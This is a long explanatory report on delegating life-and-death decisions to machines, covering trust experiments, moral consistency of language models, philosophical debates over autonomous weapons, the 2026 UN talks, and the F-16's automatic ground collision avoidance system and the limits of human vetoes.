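Each participant saw decisions by an AI that decided much as they did, one that did not, and one that had not been adjusted. Participants trusted an AI more the closer its decisions were to their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity explained about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either the matching AI or the unadjusted one, though, they chose the matching one 85% of the time. HealthComp's success rate also mattered much more when people could compare two decision-makers.

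The medics could not choose to keep the decision themselves, so the 85% doesn't mean that they would hand over 85% of their decisions. In the Moment's studies also generally hide whether a decision-maker is a human or an AI. DARPA (2022) chose this design so that people would judge only the decisions. It isolates the effect of similarity well, but it hides what Bigman and Gray's participants objected to, which was a machine making the decision. Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, ran similar trials in October 2025 and told its medics about the AI only afterwards. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, gives no results. DARPA has since moved on to cybersecurity, where according to Kitware its target is for people to delegate 85% of decisions, up from 60% in the medical phase.

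A larger problem is that people may trust a machine because it shares their faults. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. A medic who puts his own unit first would presumably feel comfortable with an AI that does the same, but this practice breaks the law whenever an enemy soldier has the more urgent wound. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants mentioned freedom from bias more often when describing computers than hospital staff, but an AI that copies one medic's loyalties would lack that advantage.

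Copying a doctor's judgement works best where several answers are defensible and someone has already ruled out the rest. If a hospital accepts both saving the most lives and saving the most years of life, a pump could follow whichever rule the doctor in charge prefers. She could then answer for its choice between A and B as if she had made it herself. The patients might still object that their survival depended on who was on duty, but that is also true in hospitals without such a pump.

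### How consistent are language models?

Most of the AI medics in these experiments are language models given instructions, but researchers have also studied how such models behave without them. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that several leading models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded a question to reverse what "no" meant. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether A should get the dose instead of B and when asked whether B should get it instead of A.

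In another 2025 study, Muhammad Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto put Moral Machine dilemmas to 52 language models. Larger models generally came closer to the average human answer, but newer versions of a model were not reliably closer than older ones. Many models also applied principles such as saving the greater number more rigidly than people do. LaCroix's objection applies here too, since an answer close to the average is not necessarily right. The average also differs between Latin America and East Asia.

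*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested models on choices between patients and found that their priorities differed markedly from people's. Many people will say that two patients have equal claims and that a coin flip should decide, but the models nearly always picked a patient, even when the researchers gave them the option of a coin flip.

For the pump, that habit may be more dangerous than odd priorities, because a confident answer hides that reasonable people would disagree. The habit is also easier to correct, since a small number of training examples often made the models more consistent and more willing to call a tie. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these three studies, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but a hospital could repeat the tests on any new model in an afternoon. It would give the model the case of A and B a few hundred times, varying the order of the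 patients and the wording of the question, and compare how often its answer changes with the 10% to 18% that Boerstler and colleagues found in people.

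## Autonomous weapons and the objection to machine decisions that are correct

A pump that gives its only dose to patient A lets patient B die, but it doesn't attack him. Once someone switches it on, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Some philosophers object to such weapons even if the weapons would choose exactly the targets a conscientious soldier would. If they are right, delegating a decision to a machine can be wrong even when the decision is morally justified, and their arguments might also count against the pump when it saves the unconscious patient.

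### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

In war, a correct decision must at least obey the laws of war. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants, but not civilians, and not combatants who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Even an attack on a legitimate target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2009 that robots might follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman explains in the journal *Existenz* that Arkin thinks a robot only has to be better than the people it replaces, not perfect. Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 survey of US troops in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. *In Defense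 of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the survey's findings on war crimes "staggering" and says they make Arkin's plan more plausible.

Arkin expects robots to do better partly because they have no need to protect themselves. A soldier at a checkpoint who can't tell whether a driver is armed may shoot out of fear, whereas a robot can wait. A robot also doesn't take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also mentions the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, who in 1988 mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, apparently because they were expecting an attack, and killed all 290 people on board.

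He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between a robot's targeting software and its weapon. The governor lets the weapon fire only if the robot's orders require an attack on the target and no rule in the governor's database forbids one. It also searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would achieve the aim with the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if even that combination would cause too much. In a simulation based on a real incident in Afghanistan, the governor blocked an attack on a crowd of Taliban fighters because they were standing in a cemetery.

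A rule about cemeteries is easy to apply once someone has marked them on a map. Telling a fighter from a farmer with a rifle, or recognizing a raised arm as surrender, is much harder. Dombrovszki (2021) replies in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that driverless cars face equally hard problems, such as understanding a police officer who directs traffic by hand. But the officer wants drivers to understand her, while guerrillas often try to look like civilians.

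Dombrovszki also thinks machines should be good at weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because this is a matter of computation. This is only partly true. A machine may well predict civilian deaths better than an officer can, but people still have to decide how many deaths are acceptable to destroy a bridge or an ammunition store, just as they have to choose the ratio of *B* to *H* for the pump.

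The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics compare robots with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and feels compassion at the right moments. Psychologists have found that real people under fire are nothing like this. Heller's criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that any existing weapon makes better decisions than a frightened 20-year-old. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on using such weapons until someone can show that they do.

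### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that no improvement in technology could remove. They began with codifiability, the question of whether people can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules. The philosopher John Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, reconstructs their argument like this:

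1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Many moral philosophers accept the second premise. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all, because a fact that favours an act in one case can count against it in another. Someone's pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a guard's pleasure in beating a prisoner makes the beating worse. Jane's defibrillator fits McDowell's description. "Shock a heart in fibrillation" is an excellent rule, but the device's designers had not allowed for a dying woman who no longer wanted the shock.

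The first premise is weaker. Danaher points out that programmers no longer have to list moral principles, since a machine can infer its own from a large set of examples.

The trouble seems to be that "codifiable" has two meanings. It can mean that people could state the principles and apply them, which McDowell and Dancy deny. Or it can mean that a computer could produce the right answers by following some procedure, however long and unreadable. A machine needs morality to be codifiable only in the second sense. Language models learned to write fluent English from examples, even though no linguist has written down all the rules of English.

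Purves and colleagues also cite Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a computer following formal rules could never reproduce the intuitive skill behind human decisions. That position was respectable when he took it but is hard to defend now. The argument's failure is no evidence that any particular weapon has good judgement, because a machine that learns from people's verdicts can also learn their prejudices, as triage programs may. Bellaby still holds in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) that the restrictions of their coding prevent autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. That may be true, but a machine might match a good person's decisions without being a full ethical agent.

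Even if the codifiability argument works, it only concerns error. Danaher distinguishes three kinds of mistake a weapon could make. It could get the facts wrong, for example by mistaking a shovel for a rifle. It could carry out a good decision badly, for example by firing a second too late. Or it could have the facts right and still misjudge what they justify. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes of fact and execution than soldiers do. Danaher then imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene. He compares him with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. There seems to be little reason to prefer the soldier.

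The argument is a good reason to have the hospital pump's software call a person when a case looks unusual. But the unconscious patient's case is the kind the designers planned for, so the argument doesn't justify withholding the drug from that patient.

### Killing the right people for the wrong reasons

Purves and colleagues have a separate argument against a weapon that never makes a mistake. In outline:

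1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one needs a mental attitude such as a belief or a desire, or one must take some fact as counting in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no such attitudes, however well it chooses.
4. So an autonomous weapon cannot act for the right reasons, and this is a serious moral objection to using it.

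Traditional just war theory requires a right intention only from those who take a country to war. Purves and colleagues extend the requirement to everything a soldier does on the battlefield, and use two stories to support this.

In one thought experiment, a man hates a certain ethnic group and would like to murder its members. When a neighbouring country populated mostly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills many of the invaders. He attacks only legitimate targets and obeys the rules on civilian harm, but he kills out of hatred. Most people find something wrong with this, even though a decent soldier could have carried out each killing.

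The man in the other story is a sociopath, who is closer to a machine. He doesn't hate anyone or enjoy killing, but he doesn't see hurting someone as a reason against an act. He too obeys the rules, and he is good at his job because other people's suffering doesn't make him hesitate. Purves and colleagues think that anyone who would be troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending an autonomous weapon. They admit that armies already contain a few sociopaths, but see a difference between failing to keep them out and recruiting them as a matter of policy.

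The stories may not support the objection. Readers naturally expect a man who kills from hatred to shoot a prisoner sooner or later, and they may be unable to set that expectation aside even though the story rules it out. The racist soldier could also be a bad man who does nothing wrong when he shoots an invader, much as Kant's shopkeeper does the right thing when he charges a fair price. In that case, the unease is about the soldier's character and does not extend to a machine, which has no character.

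Purves and colleagues think that an autonomous weapon's lack of right reasons always counts against using it, but that other considerations can outweigh this objection, for instance if the weapon makes far fewer mistakes. They apply this to landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would select whom to kill without the right reasons, whereas an ordinary mine does not select anyone. The more discriminating mine could still be an improvement, because it would spare the children.

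Danaher's percentages can be used to calculate how much weight the objection would need. In 1,000 attacks, human soldiers would pick 200 wrong targets and the weapon 50. Count each wrong target as 1 unit of wrong, and let *w* be the wrong done by any attack that lacks the right reasons. If the soldiers always have the right reasons, their total is 200 and the weapon's is 50 + 1,000*w*. The weapon's total is lower if *w* is below 0.15, so to reject the weapon, one would have to think that killing a legitimate target without the right reasons is at least 15% as bad as attacking someone who should have been spared. Many deontologists will refuse to add up wrongs like this, but anyone who says that fewer mistakes can outweigh the objection needs to make some comparison like it.

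Soldiers don't always have the right reasons either. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (Garry Young, 2022) argues that a weapon which cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This conclusion seems hasty. Suppose soldiers act from hatred or revenge in a third of their attacks and from good reasons in the rest. Judged on reasons alone, the weapon is preferable only if killing from hatred is more than three times as bad as killing for no reason. Young's argument is stronger if many soldiers are like the racist, or if the weapon also saves lives.

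### Whose reasons count?

Another reply is that the reasons behind a machine's decision can be those of the people who built it or sent it. Young raises this possibility for commanders. Dombrovszki thinks it may be enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, because the chain of command makes them responsible for what happens. He adds that the weapon's resemblance to the sociopath is deliberate, because armies want a machine that follows instructions precisely and has no moral sense to interfere.

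*A case for "killer robots"* quotes a more careful version of the argument by the philosopher Susanne Burri. She says a weapon doesn't have to deliberate about morality if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise the conditions that make killing permissible. She adds that it doesn't need to replace soldiers in every situation.

How well this reply works depends on how much the people who deploy the machine know about what it will do. If an officer sends a weapon for one hour into a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships, she knows what it will attack and why, so her reasons apply to each attack about as well as an artillery officer's reasons apply to each shell. If she sends it into a city for a month, she knows only that it will attack whoever its software classifies as a combatant. Purves and colleagues are concerned with weapons whose choices even their creators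 might not understand. With such weapons, the officer's good intentions seem too remote to be the reason a particular person was killed.

The pump does well by this standard. Its designers wanted it to inject patients who would otherwise die, and the unconscious patient is one of them. If the software has learned when to inject from thousands of past cases, the designers' reasons apply less clearly to its choices, but they still apply to the obvious emergencies.

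The right-reasons argument is harder to defend when the manufacturer set the pump to inject because the hospital can bill for each dose. The manufacturer then has the wrong reasons and the pump has none, yet nobody would want the pump to withhold the drug until the manufacturer had better motives. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill made the same point about people when he wrote that someone who saves another from drowning does what is right, even if he only hopes for a reward.

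### The argument applied to cars and defibrillators

Purves and colleagues try to condemn autonomous weapons without condemning driverless cars, which may also have to choose who dies. They argue that people build cars to make travel safer, and that cars rarely have to make lethal choices, whereas weapons make them all the time.

Dombrovszki replies that combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison should count only the civilians whom weapons kill by accident. On that count the difference is small, and Purves and colleagues haven't said how many lethal decisions are too many. His reply assumes that killing a legitimate target in a just war needs no special justification, which is part of what they dispute. But he is right that they need to say where the limit lies.

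Implanted defibrillators are a better test than driverless cars, because making life-or-death decisions is nearly all they do. If the objection depends on how often a machine makes such decisions, it should apply to defibrillators as it does to autonomous weapons. Defibrillators escape it only because their purpose is to save the patient. The difference between saving and killing then explains the objection to the weapons, and leaves little for the machine's lack of reasons to explain.

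Purves and colleagues would not be very troubled if their argument applied beyond weapons. They write that people should set a high bar for any machine that makes morally serious decisions, and that perhaps no autonomous system could meet it. They can also say that the objection applies to defibrillators but is easily outweighed, because the patient would usually die without the shock. This position is consistent, but it has the odd implication that each shock that saves a willing patient involves something regrettable that a doctor's shock would not, even though few patients could say what it is.

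Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the argument unsound even as an objection to autonomous weapons. A more modest conclusion is that acting for the right reasons matters more in killing people than in saving them. That difference needs an explanation, and the most popular one is human dignity.

### Death by algorithm

In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported on autonomous weapons. He argued that letting them decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the laws of war perfectly. A weapon's software processes a person only as data that does or doesn't match a target. The victim has no one to appeal to, and no human has considered whether he has to die. Heyns thought this treated the victim as an object.

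The philosopher Peter Asaro had made a related argument in 2012, based on the right not to be killed arbitrarily. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the reasons for it and decided it is justified. He compared this with a trial, arguing that a computer that always reached the correct verdict would still not give a defendant justice, because justice requires people to hear the evidence and deliberate.

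The usual reply is that familiar weapons do no better. A soldier who fires artillery at a position several miles away knows nothing about the people there and can't hear them plead. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that whether a bomber has a pilot makes no difference to the dignity of the people under it. He thinks the idea of dignity should protect actual individuals from grave mistreatment, such as torture or humiliation, and becomes weaker when people use it to express a general horror of machines. In his view, autonomous weapons could violate dignity, for example by terrorising a village for weeks, but weapons with human operators could do the same.

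Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, grants that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. He still thinks something is wrong with autonomous targeting, because war is a relationship between people, and a soldier must be able to see his enemies as people even while he tries to kill them. A robot can't take this attitude, and sending one may express the view that the enemy is vermin.

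Jenkins and Purves, two of the philosophers behind the right-reasons argument, reject this. In a response also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), they call Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. They add that if an army could send either soldiers or autonomous weapons, and expected the weapons to kill fewer civilians, respect for people would seem to favour sending the weapons.

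*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, which Purves and Jenkins later wrote with Michael Skerker, offers a different explanation based on an implicit contract between soldiers. By serving, each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked by other human beings, who can understand the value of the life they are taking. He does not give up the right not to be attacked by a machine, so anyone who sends one to kill him breaks the contract. This explains why artillery is acceptable, since a human being fires it. The explanation is less convincing for conscripts, who never agreed to the contract, and it hardly applies to civilians who die in lawful attacks, because they gave up no rights.

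### What a patient and an enemy soldier are owed

Most of what Heyns says about autonomous weapons is also true of life-saving devices. The software in a medical pump represents an unconscious patient only as a set of readings, and she can't appeal to it. If representing a person as data were enough to violate her dignity, a defibrillator would violate its wearer's dignity whenever it measured a heartbeat.

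In one hypothetical case, a drone finds a badly wounded enemy soldier, identifies his injury and injects a drug that stops the bleeding. In another, a drone finds the same man while he is still fighting and shoots him. Both decisions are correct, but neither drone acts for the right reasons, and both reduce him to data. Hardly anyone would say that the first drone wronged him, so any objection to the second must come from what it does to him and whether he has accepted it.

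One difference is that the wounded man would almost certainly consent to the injection but doesn't consent to the shooting. He wouldn't consent to a human enemy shooting him either, though, and the laws of war permit that. The lack of consent shows that killing needs a much stronger justification than saving, but not that a human has to make the decision, unless Skerker and colleagues are right about the terms on which soldiers fight.

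The difference in interests matters more. The injection benefits the person who receives it, whereas the shot harms him for the benefit of others. When a decision sets one person's life against other people's aims, he has a reason to want someone to consider his side, and perhaps to show mercy. A defendant has a use for a hearing because the court may harm him for everyone else's good, while a drowning person has no use for one before being rescued. Asaro's comparison with a trial is much more persuasive as a claim about people whom a decision will harm.

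If a soldier has a right to a human decision about him in particular, artillery violates that right as surely as an autonomous weapon does. If he only has a right to have a person decide to attack his position, an officer who sends an autonomous weapon there for an hour has respected it. Defenders of the dignity argument therefore have to either condemn much of modern warfare or permit some autonomous weapons. Permitting some seems better to me, but only where the officer can foresee the targets. That still leaves a strong case against weapons that roam a city for weeks looking for people who match a profile.

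Civilians have moral claims too. In Danaher's example, keeping soldiers in charge leads to 150 more wrong targets in every 1,000 attacks. Someone who insists on a human decision for the enemy's sake also has to justify that choice to the families of those 150 people.

The same reasoning applies to the patients. The unconscious woman gains from the injection and would agree to it, so she has no complaint if the machine decides correctly. The man who refuses the drug has good reason to want a person to listen to him, because the machine would be acting against his will, even though the drug would save him. Patient B, who doesn't get the only dose, dies for the sake of patient A. He has some claim to a human decision, but the pump isn't attacking him, and both patients could die waiting for a doctor.

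### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), published in May, provides the broadest recent evidence on public opinion. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries in January 2026. Respondents said how far they supported six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Within each group, the AI either advised people, acted with a human involved in the decision, or acted by itself.

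People supported the non-lethal uses more than the lethal ones, and their support fell as the AI became more independent. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. For military AI in general, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish attitude to foreign policy. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risks in AI supported its military uses more. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard military AI as a dangerous necessity.

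The survey also measured principled opposition, the belief that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control. This belief was a weak predictor of opinions about military AI as a whole, but people who held it were more likely to oppose fully autonomous lethal force. That link is unsurprising because the two questions cover nearly the same thing.

Jungherr and colleagues say they did not study opposition that depends on outcomes. One respondent may think that an autonomous weapon will mistake farmers for fighters, while another thinks that no machine should kill anyone, even if it never makes a mistake. Both can sincerely call lethal autonomy morally unacceptable, and the survey would record the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the outcome, for example by telling randomly chosen groups that the weapon kills as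 many civilians as soldiers do, half as many, or none. Only the first respondent should become more favourable as the number falls.

There is some evidence that both kinds of people exist. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and Maxey in which some opposition came from moral conviction and some depended on how effective the weapons would be. In an earlier experiment, published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when the weapons would protect US troops, although protecting troops is not the same as choosing targets correctly. In Bigman and Gray's drone study, success raised approval of the computer and the colonel by similar amounts, so a gap in approval remained.

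### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed such negotiations before the treaty's review conference in November.

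They did not succeed. On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

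The final wording was a compromise. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia refused to accept the verb "negotiate", so the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that there was still no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

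The Red Cross wants the rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Under these rules, a weapon that attacks only missiles or empty vehicles could remain legal, because it targets no one who might have a claim to a human decision. Russia and the United States would both have to agree to any such ban for it to become part of the convention.

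## An aircraft that takes control from its pilot, and who answers for the result

Since 2014, software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has taken the controls of US Air Force F-16 fighters from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. This reverses the arrangement that campaigners against autonomous weapons want, in which a person can stop the machine. When the pilot is unconscious, Auto GCAS resembles an implanted defibrillator. But it also acts when he is awake and thinks he is flying safely, so it is a harder case than the defibrillator for deciding how far people should delegate.

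In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). A recorded voice in the cockpit told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted "two recover" three times over the radio from another jet. Auto GCAS, the jet's software for avoiding ground collisions, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor told Airman Magazine, in *Point Of Recovery*, that at first he didn't know whether the student had woken up or the software had acted. They found out from the recording of the cockpit display.

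### How the software predicts a crash

In an accident called controlled flight into terrain, a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or too busy to notice. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system of that name, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that the accident rate stayed the same after the military added several warning systems. Pilots turned some of them off because of false alarms, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to any warning.

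Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain the calculation, which the computer keeps repeating during the flight:

1. The navigation system finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of ground heights.
2. The software scans a fan-shaped area of the map ahead, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides the area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground ahead.
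3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started to escape now, by rolling level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity (5 g).
4. If any part of that path touches the ground in the side view, the autopilot starts the escape.

Because fighter pilots often dive on purpose, the system takes control only when it is almost too late to avoid hitting the ground. The engineers added a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted path, so the software acts slightly before the last possible moment.

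### Why it waits

To find out how large that margin could be, test pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable and rated their anxiety. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment a hard pull-up would clear the ground. They considered earlier recoveries a nuisance.

A simplified calculation shows how little room this leaves. Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 820 feet per second (about 485 knots), so that it loses 580 feet of height every second. If rolling level takes one second, it loses 580 feet before the pull-up starts. At 5 g, about 4 g is left to bend the path upwards after gravity, and the height lost in the pull-up is roughly

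*v*²(1 − cos 45°) / 4*g* = 820² × 0.293 / 128.8 ≈ 1,530 feet.

The last chance to escape therefore comes about 2,110 feet above the ground. The pilots' 1.5 seconds add 870 feet, so the software has to wait until about 2,980 feet to avoid annoying a pilot who may be in full control, and then act by about 2,110 feet to prevent a crash.

The designers ranked their aims in an order that may seem strange for a life-saving system. Griffin and colleagues give three rules, in which each overrides those below it:

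1. The system must not cause an accident.
2. It must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. It must prevent collisions with the ground.

The F-16's system stays inactive if a rescue might harm the aircraft or block the mission. Saving the pilot is therefore its lowest priority, whereas Asimov's laws put protecting people first. Under the F-16's rules, a crash that the system fails to prevent doesn't count as harm it caused. Many deontologists similarly distinguish between doing harm and allowing it.

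There is also a consequentialist case for this order. Pilots almost never need rescuing, so a system that was quick to intervene would mostly endanger or annoy pilots who were safe. They would then switch it off, and it would save nobody. Taken literally, though, the first rule would forbid every rescue, because no manoeuvre near the ground is free of risk, so the engineers had to decide how much risk to accept. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. Even if those tests were independent and typical of real flying, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560 (3/1,670, at 95% confidence). That risk would be well worth taking for a pilot about to hit the ground, but not for one who was safe.

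### Lives saved and pilots' trust

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. The Air Force had earlier predicted that it would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life, according to Airman Magazine. The total may have risen since 2023, as the Air Force was still extending and upgrading the system in May 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes it is designed to prevent.

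Pilots can override a recovery or switch the system off, so it saves lives only if they trust it. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots. Their trust depended most on the system's record of avoiding false alarms. They also trusted it more because the recovery was the same pull-up they had learned in training, and because two arrowheads on the display moved towards each other as a recovery approached, so a conscious pilot could see it coming and pull up himself.

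Niedober and colleagues asked pilots and engineers how much automation they would be comfortable with, on a scale from 1 (the human does nearly everything) to 10 (the computer does everything and decides whether to tell anyone). Of the test pilots, 65% chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did, as did 80% of the 15 engineers. These pilots had flown with the system, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants had to imagine HealthComp. Some of the pilots had also helped to improve the system, so they were probably more favourable than other pilots. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on the system, told the pilots' association AOPA that ordinary pilots had resisted it but changed their minds within weeks of its introduction (AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*). His account is plausible, but he isn't neutral because he worked on the system.

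Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect it to save them might fly more recklessly. If it prevents 98% of crashes, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many emergencies for deaths to return to their earlier level. If it prevented only 60%, two and a half times as many would be enough. Overconfidence is therefore more likely to do harm when the system is less reliable.

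### What Moor and Kuflik would allow

Moor held in 1979 that people should let computers make decisions where experience shows that computers are competent, but never let them choose our basic goals and values. He thought the evidence needed to show competence depends on how clear the standards are for a correct decision. If they are clear, a record of correct decisions is enough, just as it hardly matters whether a gambler who keeps picking winning horses can explain how he does it. When the standards are fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, nobody can count the correct decisions, so we have to examine the reasons for each decision.

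Auto GCAS does well on this test. It is easy to check whether an aircraft hit the ground, the system's record is good, and people decided that the mission should rank above preventing a collision. The pump that saves the unconscious woman could build up a similar record. But no record could show that the pump is competent to choose between patients A and B, because people disagree about which choice is correct. The pump would have to give reasons for its choice, and someone would have to judge them.

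Kerr and Millar (2019) go further than Moor in one respect. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, they argue that if the evidence shows a robot is the better expert, people should sometimes give it the authority to decide, as a sensible person defers to a specialist.

The philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999), in *Computers in control*, argues that people can reasonably defer to an expert, human or machine, but can't reasonably give up responsibility for overseeing it. They must check from time to time that it still does the job they gave it, and be ready to take its authority away. Otherwise, they lose touch with the experience that went into the program and can no longer notice its mistakes. He also thinks there is a limit to how much of our lives we can hand over to anyone or anything else, even if the results are better, because a meaningful life requires us to use our own abilities.

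That last argument applies more to a machine that chose someone's career than to one that pulls an aircraft out of a dive, because few people find meaning in controlling an aircraft for the last second and a half before a crash.

### What a veto is worth

An unconscious pilot can't override Auto GCAS, and a conscious one who disagrees with it has perhaps a second to realise that it has acted, work out why and stop it. Kuflik asks for the power to withdraw the machine's authority, which the Air Force has. If he required a veto over every decision instead, the system would fail his test when it is most useful. The Air Force can study the recordings, correct the map or disable the software across the whole fleet. A hospital could similarly review all of the pump's injections each month, which would protect later patients but not help anyone the pump had already harmed.

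People tend to approve what a machine proposes, so giving them more time doesn't guarantee better supervision. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%.

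A doctor who often disagrees with the machine may not help either. Suppose the machine is right in 95 of 100 cases, and she catches half of its five mistakes but also blocks 5% of its correct decisions. She then corrects 2.5 decisions and spoils 4.75. When both kinds of error are equally bad, her veto helps only if the share of mistakes she catches is more than 19 times the share of correct decisions she blocks (0.95/0.05). For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 99. So as the machine improves, a veto becomes more likely to do harm, unless the doctor saves it for cases where she has information the machine lacks, such as a refusal that nobody recorded.

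Because people tend to stop checking decision tools, *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* argues that, with some exceptions, nobody should use one for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better than a human. This seems right, since a machine whose supervisor always agrees is in effect deciding alone. The rule is harder to apply when no human is available, because a pump that is somewhat worse than a good doctor is still much better than no doctor.

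### The responsibility gap

If Auto GCAS flew a healthy pilot into a hillside, someone would have to answer for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that for some machines nobody could. In outline:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. A machine that goes on learning can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
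3. So nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered, its programmers can say they warned of such errors, and its commander can say he didn't choose the target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

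The argument hardly applies to Auto GCAS, which, as Hobbs and Li note, uses no machine learning. Investigators could trace a bad recovery to a wrong height on the map, a faulty sensor or the margin the engineers chose. The engineers whom Niedober and colleagues interviewed said their profession made them responsible for the pilot's safety.

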